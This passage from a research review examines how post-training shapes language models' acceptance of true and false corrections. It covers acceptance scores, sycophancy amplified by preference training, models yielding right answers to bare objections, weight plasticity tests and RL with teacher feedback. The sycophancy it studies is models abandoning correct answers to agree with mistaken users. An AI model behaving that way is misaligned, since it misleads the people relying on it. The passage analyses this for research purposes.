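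A stronger prior can also lower the score. If training divides A's odds of accepting any correction by 4, A accepts 50% of true corrections and 6% of false ones. The score falls from 60 to 44 points, although the odds of accepting a true correction are still 16 times the odds of accepting a false one. Reporting this odds ratio helps distinguish a model that has become less likely to accept corrections in general from one that has become worse at telling true corrections from false ones.

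Models also tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. A model that accepted corrections whenever it was unsure would therefore get a positive score without judging the corrections. The protocol for Olmo 3 avoids this by giving each wrong answer both a true correction and a false one, which must support a different wrong answer.

### False facts in one sentence or several

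Most studies of prompts that contradict a model's memory use only false facts. In September 2026, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the base and instruct versions of three small models. A short prompt stated, for example, that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then began the same sentence again and stopped before the name of the sport. A longer prompt added invented details, such as a career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

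| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Longer passage, base | Longer passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruct models resisted one-sentence falsehoods but followed longer passages that were just as false almost every time. They were responding to how the prompt presented the claim, not to whether it was true. The experiment included no true corrections, so it gives only half of the acceptance score. If the instruct models reject true one-sentence corrections just as often, they may be no better at telling true from false. Pandere and colleagues point out that this resistance could make a model reject brief but legitimate updates.

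The prompts' format probably explains some of the difference. The short prompt repeats the start of its own sentence word for word, so a base model can complete it by copying, whether or not it accepts the claim. The longer prompt mentions the false answer several times and ends with a question and the start of an answer. The prompts therefore differ in length, repetition and format all at once. None of them used a chat template, so the instruct models weren't tested in their usual format.

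Other comparisons also mostly show that post-training reduces the prompt's influence. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally followed contradicting text at least as often as their instruct versions did, although the instruct version of Qwen3 8B followed it 18.1% more. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), context lowered base models' performance on a factual dataset by 13.5–31.9% and instruction-tuned models' by 4.5–15.3%.

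Yet current commercial models can be very quick to accept false statements in a prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%, when a single false sentence came before the question. Even on the best-known third of the facts, four of the five models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Many of the false answers may therefore be reasonable guesses about what the user wanted.

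Even with clear instructions, a model can rely on the wrong source. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage in the prompt. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the two agreed. A tester should therefore tell the model which source to use, and test both instructions.

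### The attention heads behind the choice

An attention layer contains many attention heads, and each gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. Earlier research found that some heads in the later layers mainly bring in the answer from the prompt, and others mainly the answer from memory. Pandere and colleagues investigated whether post-training replaces these heads or only changes their influence.

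They ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's output moved the model between the false answer and the true one. In each family, at least eight of the top ten heads were the same in the base and instruct versions. They also estimated whether each head moved the model towards the prompt or towards memory, and found that only two or three heads per family had changed direction between the two versions.

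To check that these heads affect the answer, they replaced the output of the five most important prompt-reading heads with its average value. The rate at which the base models followed one-sentence falsehoods fell by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. The instruct models' rates started much lower and fell by 10, 12 and 34 points. As a share of the original rate, the drops were 46–95% in the base models and 38–92% in the instruct models, so the heads seem to have a similar effect in both. Changing five random heads from the later layers had almost no effect on average.

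Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights existing parts instead of building new ones. If so, a model that ignores its prompt may still have the parts needed to read it, which would fit the quick recoveries after Spectrum Tuning and recognition training. But an instruct model starts from its base model's weights, so a large overlap is expected, and the overlap doesn't identify the change that made the models more sceptical. The connections between parts changed more than the heads did, especially in Qwen. The evidence also comes from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and a single dataset, where most questions were about athletes and every answer was one token long. It doesn't show whether the same heads handle true corrections or a user's objections.

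### Earlier findings on ignored context

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) had already suggested in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of its prompt. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three instruction datasets and tested them throughout training. The tests used passages with invented facts, and instructions to finish a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

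In every combination of model and dataset, reliance on the prompt rose and then fell, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. In one run, Llama 2's reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have seen a small improvement and missed the decline.

Goyal and colleagues traced this pattern to the training data. A model can answer some examples only by reading the prompt, such as a request to rank players from a table of scores. Others contain text the model doesn't need, such as an overview of Messi's career followed by a question about which country he plays for. Early in training, the model makes its biggest errors on examples that require the prompt, so the updates teach it to read the prompt. Once it can do that, more of the remaining error comes from examples it could answer from memory,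 and relying on memory reduces that error further.

They proved that this reversal happens in a simplified one-layer model, and an experiment with real data supports it. Reliance on the prompt still declined when they trained only on examples that included some context. But it barely fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context.

Adding examples with deliberately false facts was less successful. It made the model follow altered biographies more often but didn't help with the sayings, and it lowered accuracy on a standard reading test from 76% to 62%. The model had learned to expect the text to contradict its memory.

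*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) linked a similar loss to the chat template. The researchers hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to find it. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models, but their performance recovered when the researchers removed the template. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. With the template, the models attended less to the user's text and more to their own response, which made them less likely to find the sentence even though they were still able to.

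Their remedy was to label the training examples that depend on the user's text:

1. Run a model that has already had instruction tuning on each example, and measure how much attention its response pays to the user's messages.
2. If the attention score is above 0.6, add a special token to the user's message. This applied to only 10–23% of the instructions, depending on the dataset.
3. Train on all the examples as usual.
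4. Add the same token to a new prompt when the answer should come from the text.

Accuracy on a reading test rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Scores on the hidden-sentence test rose more in some cases. After training on one dataset, Llama 2 7B went from 34% to 70% on that test, but its general chat score fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Chat scores fell in three of the nine combinations and rose in the other six.

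Later methods have had larger effects. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) found that training on examples with supporting text made models attend more to that text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested several methods on questions whose passages contain altered facts. Context-DPO, a form of preference training that favours answers based on the passage, raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the passage's answer from 49.0% to 76.7%. It had almost no effect on Qwen3 8B (64.2% before and 63.9% after). Preference training that rewards the use of context can therefore increase it, though not in every model.

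The paper's method, ProbeRAG, detects conflicts in the model's internal activations and trains the model to attend to the conflicting statements. It reached 91.7% with Llama and 94.3% with Qwen. But a model that accepted every statement in its context would score highest on this benchmark, so these results don't show that ProbeRAG makes a model better at telling true corrections from false ones.

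### How a reward for agreement spreads

Sycophancy is the opposite failure, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training can increase it, using the same formula for the ideal trained model as the first section. Divide the starting model's possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree with the mistake and those that correct it. Training then changes the odds of agreement like this:

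new odds = old odds · M₁/M₀

M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If M₁ is larger than M₀, training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt. For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, and β is 3. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so the trained model agrees 53% of the time.

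Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the reward model scores agreement lower on average. Suppose all correcting answers get a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers get −0.5 and the other 10% get +2. Agreeing answers then average −0.25, so mild training (β = 0.1) makes agreement slightly rarer. But stronger training (β = 3) with the same reward model favors the few high-scoring answers so heavily that the odds of agreement rise about fortyfold.

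Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistaken user or to answers that correct them. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, or had the user object to the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. Preference training could therefore make a model better at resisting some false claims and worse at resisting others.

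In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned one.

One proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from rising above the starting model's level is (1/β) · log(M₁/M₀). The developer has to know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would also teach the model to reject true corrections.

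### Which stage of training makes models yield

Studies of real checkpoints disagree about how much preference training contributes. In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model series with three measures of sycophancy. In one, the user disputed right answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly elaborate arguments. These are the rates at which the models gave up a right answer for a wrong one:

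| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Across all three measures, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after instruction tuning came during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

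Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly develops before preference training. They also scored the training data using a pattern of internal activations linked to sycophancy. Instruction examples scored about as high as preference examples, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. But the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three series, so the preference comparisons still favoured sycophancy. Other models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the instruction data.

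The amount of sycophantic data may also matter less than the contrast between answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerged during DPO. When they instead trained the instruction-tuned model to imitate only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. Six methods that compare preferred answers with rejected ones all raised it at least as much as the original DPO. The model learned from the difference between the answers, which an average score for each dataset doesn't capture. Yang and colleagues also saw OLMo 3's sycophancy rise during DPO, by 2.2 to 4.0 points across all three measures, so the two studies disagree mainly about the size of the effect.

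*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how strongly a model favors its answer from how much a user's suggestion shifts that preference. The study gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model series, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It measured the model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer against the answer a user suggests, with and without the suggestion.

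Post-training widened the gap between the models' first and second choices by a factor of about two to twenty. Putting "I think the answer is B" before the question usually moved the trained models' log-odds at least as much as the base models', but it changed fewer of their answers because the gap was wider. Counting changed answers would therefore misleadingly suggest that the trained models had become less sycophantic. The wider gap also makes true corrections less likely to change wrong answers.

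The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The researchers replied to right answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and no alternative. The three base models that could do the task mostly kept their answers, and rarely gave up the ones they were most confident in. All the trained models gave up their answers more often than their base models did. The released models gave up more than half of their right answers on the fifth of questions where they were least confident, and 6–52% on the fifth where they were most confident.

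Preference training had no consistent effect here either. In the Tülu 3 series, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave in most often and DPO made it give in less, while OLMo 2 gave in more after each stage. Yang and colleagues found the same difference between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 on disputed facts, which suggests that the choice of training data matters more than whether DPO is used.

The two studies disagree about base models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, base models gave up 59–78% of their right answers, more than any of the trained versions. The users in those tests offered arguments and citations, and the models replied in free text, which base models often handle badly. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured only the probabilities of the answer letters. These differences may explain the disagreement.

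### Tests with both kinds of pushback

Few of these studies measure how often models accept true corrections. The chemistry models described earlier, which were told that every answer was wrong, are a rough example of what such a measurement could show. If accepting a true verdict means finding the right answer, these models' acceptance scores were between about −16 and −26 points, so they would have done better to ignore the verdict.

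*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones, and finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before its new answer. If it can reason first, a model can find its mistake even when the objection contains no information. A test that allows only a one-letter reply, like the one by Yao and colleagues, may therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it would be in ordinary use.

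The same paper describes a risk in trying to remove sycophancy. An earlier analysis had found that an internal direction associated with sycophancy also affects agreement with users who are right, and that suppressing one kind of agreement can suppress the other. *Room to Reconsider* extends this finding to self-correction. A developer who tests a model only on false corrections could conclude that it has become more accurate when it has become less likely to accept any correction.

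Some current models resist false objections well. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests this with a student who presents correct work on an engineering problem and insists it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 76.0%. All three confirmed correct work more often than they solved the same problems themselves. A model that approved everything would score 100% on this test, so the result is more informative alongside a test with faulty work.

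### Resisting evidence and yielding to people

The same model can ignore good evidence and give in to a bare objection, because post-training can change its response to each separately. Suppose the log-odds of changing an answer are the sum of three parts: minus the model's initial lead, plus the effect of any evidence, plus the effect of a user's objection. In a base model, the lead is 2, evidence adds 3 and an objection adds nothing. Training raises the lead to 5 and the effect of an objection to 6, and leaves the effect of evidence at 3. These are the chances that each model changes its answer:

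| What the model sees | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in a document, with no objection | 73% | 12% |
| An objection without evidence | 12% | 73% |
| An objection with evidence | 73% | 98% |

The trained model seems to change its answers too little in response to documents and too much in response to users. When true corrections come with evidence and false ones don't, it accepts 98% of the true ones, compared with 73% for the base model, but its acceptance score is 25 points, compared with the base model's 61. Training did not change its response to evidence.

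These numbers are invented, but Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern. The trained models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 12–52% of the time when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and 61–100% of the time when the user sent it after the model had answered. OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct switched about as often however sure they had been. But Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of the answers it was most sure of, so post-training doesn't have to produce this behaviour.

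Models don't always give in more when a false statement comes in a second turn. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude followed a false statement 85.1% of the time when it came after Claude's answer, less often than when it came before the question. The later message attributed the disagreement to a new source rather than to the user, which may explain why the effect was reversed, although the models and questions also differed.

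To separate these effects, a tester can give the model the same correction in several forms:

1. Prepare stored answers and true and false corrections as in the protocol for Olmo 3.
2. Write each correction with and without supporting reasons, keeping the length similar.
3. Present it once as a document from a named source and once as the user's own objection, both after the model's answer.
4. Add a control that mentions the suggested answer without endorsing it. Yao and colleagues found that a bare mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.
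5. Let the model reason before it answers, then repeat the test with short replies.

If the trained model resists corrections from both documents and users more than the starting model does, by a similar amount in log-odds, it probably has a stronger prior. If giving reasons for a correction makes less difference than before, the model has become less sensitive to evidence. If only user objections change its answer more often than before, whether they are true or false, training has made it more sycophantic.

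## Testing how readily further training changes the model

If a model keeps rejecting users' true corrections in conversation, its developer can train it again. A few hundred new examples might fix the problem or barely help, depending on the model's weight plasticity, or how readily training changes it. Weight plasticity must be tested separately because a model's current answers don't show how fast it will learn.

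### Equal scores, unequal learning

Two models can give identical answers and still change by different amounts under the same further training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It returns its input unchanged both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1, so no test of its answers could tell the two versions apart. But one step of plain gradient descent changes the product of the weights in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore moves the second version's output about 50 times as far.

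The scores of real language models can also be a poor guide to how well they learn from further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Of the values they tried on a heavily trained 1B OLMo 2 model, the usual 0.1 gave the best text prediction after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best scores after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

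Scores before RL are also an unreliable guide to scores after it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B different amounts of SFT and then the same RL. The score before RL explained only 43% of the variation in the score after it. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts was a better predictor. When they varied the SFT dataset, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the final score, compared with 0.69 for ordinary accuracy. This makes sense because RL can reinforce a right answer only if the model sometimes gives it.

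The type of further training matters for the same reason. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one with probability p. The average push that each method gives to the log-odds of the right answer is proportional to:

| Probability of the right answer, p | Reinforcement learning, p(1 − p) | Supervised training, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
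| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

RL updates a model that is nearly certain of the wrong answer about one-thirteenth as strongly as an undecided one, while supervised training updates it twice as strongly. A stronger prior alone could therefore make a model look hard to change in an RL test and easy to change in a supervised one.

### How to run the test

These steps mostly follow Schulz, who compared pairs of copies of one model:

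1. **Copy both models** and train the copies on the same data, in the same order, for the same number of updates. Discard the copies afterwards.
2. **Start with a fresh optimiser and an empty prompt.** Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients, which could carry the effects of earlier training into the test.
3. **Choose a new task** that neither repeats nor reverses earlier training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that moving a model back towards an earlier stage of its training was easier than moving it forward. A task that brought back base-model behaviour would therefore make a post-trained model look unusually plastic.
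4. **Try several learning rates**, since a rate that suits one model may be too high or too low for the other.
5. **Measure performance** before the first update and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, continuing for longer on a harder task. Subtract each model's own starting score.
6. **Retest older abilities**, because a model can learn the new task quickly and forget others.

Researchers don't agree on a single score. Han and colleagues used performance after fine-tuning, which favours a model that was already better before it. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) subtracted the score before training, which favours a model that starts badly and has more room to improve. The whole learning curve shows both the final score and the improvement, and also distinguishes a model that learns slowly from one that stops improving early.

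Schulz also rescaled the weights before the test, without changing the models' answers, to remove differences like the one between the two small models above. This helps with finding a cause, but a developer who only wants to know how much training a correction will take would do better to test the model with its original weights.

### Heavy supervised training before reinforcement learning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested whether too much SFT makes a model harder to improve with RL. They trained EvoLM-4B on 100,000 maths examples and saved it after 2 and 32 passes through the data. Both versions then had the same RL on maths problems. These scores give equal weight to a maths average and an average on other subjects:

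| Supervised training | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The model with 32 passes started slightly ahead but finished 2.1 points behind. A lack of room to improve can't explain this, because the other model reached a higher score.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of the problem before RL began. The two models had almost the same accuracy on one set of maths problems (15.2% and 15.8%). But the average entropy of their next-token probabilities was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32, so the second model usually put nearly all the probability on one token. Its accuracy also improved less when it had several attempts at a problem. A small subset of its weights had moved very far from their values in the base model.

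During RL, this model had larger gradients, but its weights moved less. This can happen because Adam scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, and gradients that keep changing direction largely cancel out. The signs appeared alongside the smaller gain, but the comparison doesn't show which of them caused it. Checking for low entropy takes little compute, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to screen checkpoints for it before RL.

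The repair, which Liu and colleagues call Rejuvenation, has three steps:

1. Average the over-trained model's weights with the base model's, half and half.
2. Find the tokens where training changed the model's certainty most, and identify the neurons that contribute most to its predictions there.
3. Reset those neurons to their values in the base model, then start RL.

The 12.1-point gain overstates the repair's benefit, because the repair first cut the model's score from 10.0 to 5.4. The final score is a fairer measure, and it was 2.6 points higher with the repair than without it. With merging alone, the final score was 17.0, the same as for the model with 2 passes.

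Resetting neurons added another 0.5 points when the top 1% were selected for each token, which was the setting the researchers chose. Selecting 0.5% or 4% instead gave final scores of 16.7 and 15.6, both lower than with merging alone. The researchers give one score per setting without error bars, so the evidence for merging is much stronger than for resetting.

The repair also slightly raised the final score of the model that had only 2 passes, from 17.0 to 17.6. Its maths average fell by 1.1 points, while the average on other subjects rose by 2.2. Part of the benefit may therefore come from recovering the base model's general abilities rather than from making the model easier to train.

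The differences were smaller when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle customer service requests with tools. After RL, the moderately trained model averaged 53.8 overall, the over-trained one 52.5 and the repaired one 53.9. The over-trained model did worse than the moderately trained one on retail requests, which the RL had covered (70.3% against 78.3%), but better on airline requests, which the RL had not covered (19.9% against 16.1%).

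Thirty-two passes at a constant learning rate is extreme, but the problem can appear with fewer. Kang and colleagues found that training for eight passes through the same data, rather than two, gave a higher score before RL but a lower score after it. The training objective also matters. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT, a variant of SFT that gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely, produced a stronger model before RL, but RL then improved it less.

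Ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily make a model harder to train further. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, compared base and instruction-tuned models as starting points for more training. The instruction-tuned models gave similar results, or better ones when their post-training had added useful skills. None of these experiments isolates preference training, so they don't show whether DPO or RLHF makes further training harder.

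### Twin copies with the same rewards

Schulz tested whether a round of RL can change how fast a model learns afterward. The design comes from 1960s experiments on learned helplessness, in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. The dogs without control later tended not to escape shocks even when they could.

Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which each copy chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 updates, Schulz trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer tokens, testing each of the four possible sequences as the new target.

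The copies with control gained 4.02 points more expected reward than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. The difference was 3.02 points in a repeat with eight separately trained starting models and 3.90 points in a repeat with the larger Qwen3-1.7B. In the first eight pairs, both copies performed about equally well after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not their eventual performance.

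This difference could mean that control helped one copy or that a lack of control harmed the other. To find out, Schulz trained reference copies without rewards from the game, giving them only the practice on a second game that every copy received. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Their twins, which couldn't control their rewards, gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies (interval −0.22 to 1.50), so those rewards did little or no harm overall. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase weight plasticity, at least in this setting.

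Control also changed what the copies practised. Copies with control chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins chose it in 634. Copies that only imitated the answers of those with control, without their rewards, gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, so practice alone could explain most of the advantage.

A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both twins trained on identical answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one twin's rewards followed a rule. That twin gained 8.67 points more on a new game with three choices and three turns, and it was ahead in all 16 pairs. It also started 2.92 points higher. Gains are measured from each twin's own starting score, which removes this lead, but a better start can still make probability rise faster.

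The first experiment has better evidence that a model's current answers can mislead about how further training will change it. On two of the four targets, the copies with control began behind their twins but were about 10 and 12 points ahead after four updates. Schulz then predicted the learning curves from each copy's starting answers and how a small change in its weights would alter them. When the twins in the prediction differed only in their starting answers, the advantage almost disappeared. The advantage therefore came from how training changed the answers, which was also how the two small models with the same output differed.

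The experiments used small models playing button games, and training updated only part of their weights. Schulz suggests that noisy graders in real post-training might also slow a model's later learning, since their rewards follow its answers less closely, but nobody has tested this yet. It is also unclear whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers, or whether any training that consistently pushes the answers in one direction would have the same effect.

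### Effects of long pretraining and model size

Some of the difference between two models may come from pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the decline. They saw no such decline in 7B models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

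Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added random noise of the same size to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. Fine-tuning made SmolLM3 forget much more once its developers had begun lowering the rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is mainly correlational.

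On their account, overtrained models are more plastic, meaning they learn new things and forget old ones more readily, which is nearly the opposite of being unable to learn. A score after fine-tuning can't show whether a model failed to learn or forgot what it knew, because responding well to instructions depends on both new habits and old knowledge, so the test above measures older abilities separately.

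Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured new learning more directly. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages, and periodically trained a copy on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight. They scored each copy by its average prediction error while it learned, so a poor start also worsened the score. At first, more training on the eight languages usually improved the score, but every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese.

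Larger models reached this point later. The amount of training before the decline grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so a model ten times as large could train about 6.7 times as long before declining. If the trend holds, a 1B model would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens and a 7B model after about 9 trillion. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, which would put it past the turning point. But it is more than 20 times larger than any model tested, and the main experiment switched languages every 5 billion tokens. Three smaller models also declined when trained on all the languages together.

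The researchers found no internal sign that reliably tracked the loss of plasticity. Larger weights, inactive neurons and unusual attention patterns each accompanied it in some models but not others. High certainty before RL may therefore be a useful warning in models like EvoLM-4B, but not a general measure of plasticity.

### Why one test can't replace the other

The experiments in this section tested how readily further training changes a model's weights. They didn't test how the model responds to hints or corrections in a prompt. No published study appears to have measured both in the same models before and after preference or reinforcement training.

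A model that ignores its prompt isn't necessarily hard to retrain. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama models towards one side, and the models then hardly responded to instructions to take the other, but a short round of recognition training reversed this. They didn't give the starting model the same recognition training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier training had made Llama faster or slower to learn.

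A model that learns quickly through weight updates does not necessarily use its prompt well. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that making real language models memorise more information could overwrite their ability to learn from context.

A model's ability to learn from further training and its response to in-context feedback could still decline together for a shared reason. A model that is almost certain of one answer rarely produces other answers for RL to reward, and it may also repeat that answer when a user says it is wrong. To test this, a developer could merge an over-trained model with its base model at several strengths and run both tests on each version, using the same stored answers and hints. If merging improved later RL but didn't change the effect of a hint on the log-odds, it would have restored only the ability to learn from further training.

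## Training models to learn from feedback in conversation

Single-turn RL never rewards a model for what it does after someone replies to its answer. Two February 2026 papers from largely the same group at Google DeepMind instead give the model a teacher and reward it for reaching the right answer by the end of the conversation. The "try again" training described earlier is similar, but its only feedback is that the answer was wrong.

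### Practice with a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with language feedback, or RL²F. It turns any problem with a checkable answer into a conversation:

1. The model in training, called the student, attempts the problem.
2. A program checks the answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation.
3. After a wrong answer, a second model, called the teacher, explains what went wrong. The teacher can see the reference solution or the results of hidden tests, but its instructions are to give guidance without revealing the answer.
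4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its prompt. If it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
5. An update to the student's weights makes successful conversations more likely.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from having the solution. Developers can therefore reuse their existing single-turn RL problems without paying people to write corrections. The student's weights stay fixed during each conversation, so if its first answer is wrong, it can earn a reward only by changing that answer in context.

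The hints also let the student learn from harder problems. The second paper, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), uses the algorithm GRPO, which here samples eight conversations about each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, the student learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a student solves a problem 2% of the time without hints and 30% of the time with them. Its chance of at least one success in eight is 15% without hints and 94% with them.

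A higher score after this training could therefore reflect more mathematical knowledge rather than better use of feedback. Knowing more mathematics should improve the student's first answer, whereas using feedback better should improve only the later ones.

### Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 with a teacher

Before training any model, Klissarov and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) and OpenAI's GPT-5. The problems came from HardMath2, the Codeforces programming contests, the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They scored each model by the share of problems it had solved by each turn.

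Larger Gemini models tended to do better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HardMath2, those two started with almost the same accuracy, so GPT-5's lead came from later turns. All four models still failed to solve many problems after several rounds of feedback, and the researchers concluded that leading models struggle to use corrections.

They don't report how well the model does when it retries without hints, or estimate how many problems it could solve with good hints, so we can't tell how much the hints helped or how much more they could have helped.

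The 0.3% leak rate mentioned earlier comes from these tests. It measures how often hints revealed the solution, but a hint can also give away part of it. In the conversation about the differential equation, the trained copy of Gemini Flash wrote that the hint was to reconsider whether u tends to 1. The 1 is the first term of the correct answer, 1 + 1/√(x − t).

### Single-turn RL and RL²F on new tasks

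Klissarov and colleagues then trained two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of hard maths problems, one with RL²F and the other with single-turn RL. On HardMath2, the RL²F copy nearly reached the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro over several turns of feedback, while the single-turn RL copy improved only slightly on the starting model.

They also tested both copies on three kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered, again with a teacher:

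| Task | Starting model | Single-turn RL | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

RL²F raised all three scores, though two-thirds of the average gain came from the language puzzles. Single-turn RL left the average score unchanged.

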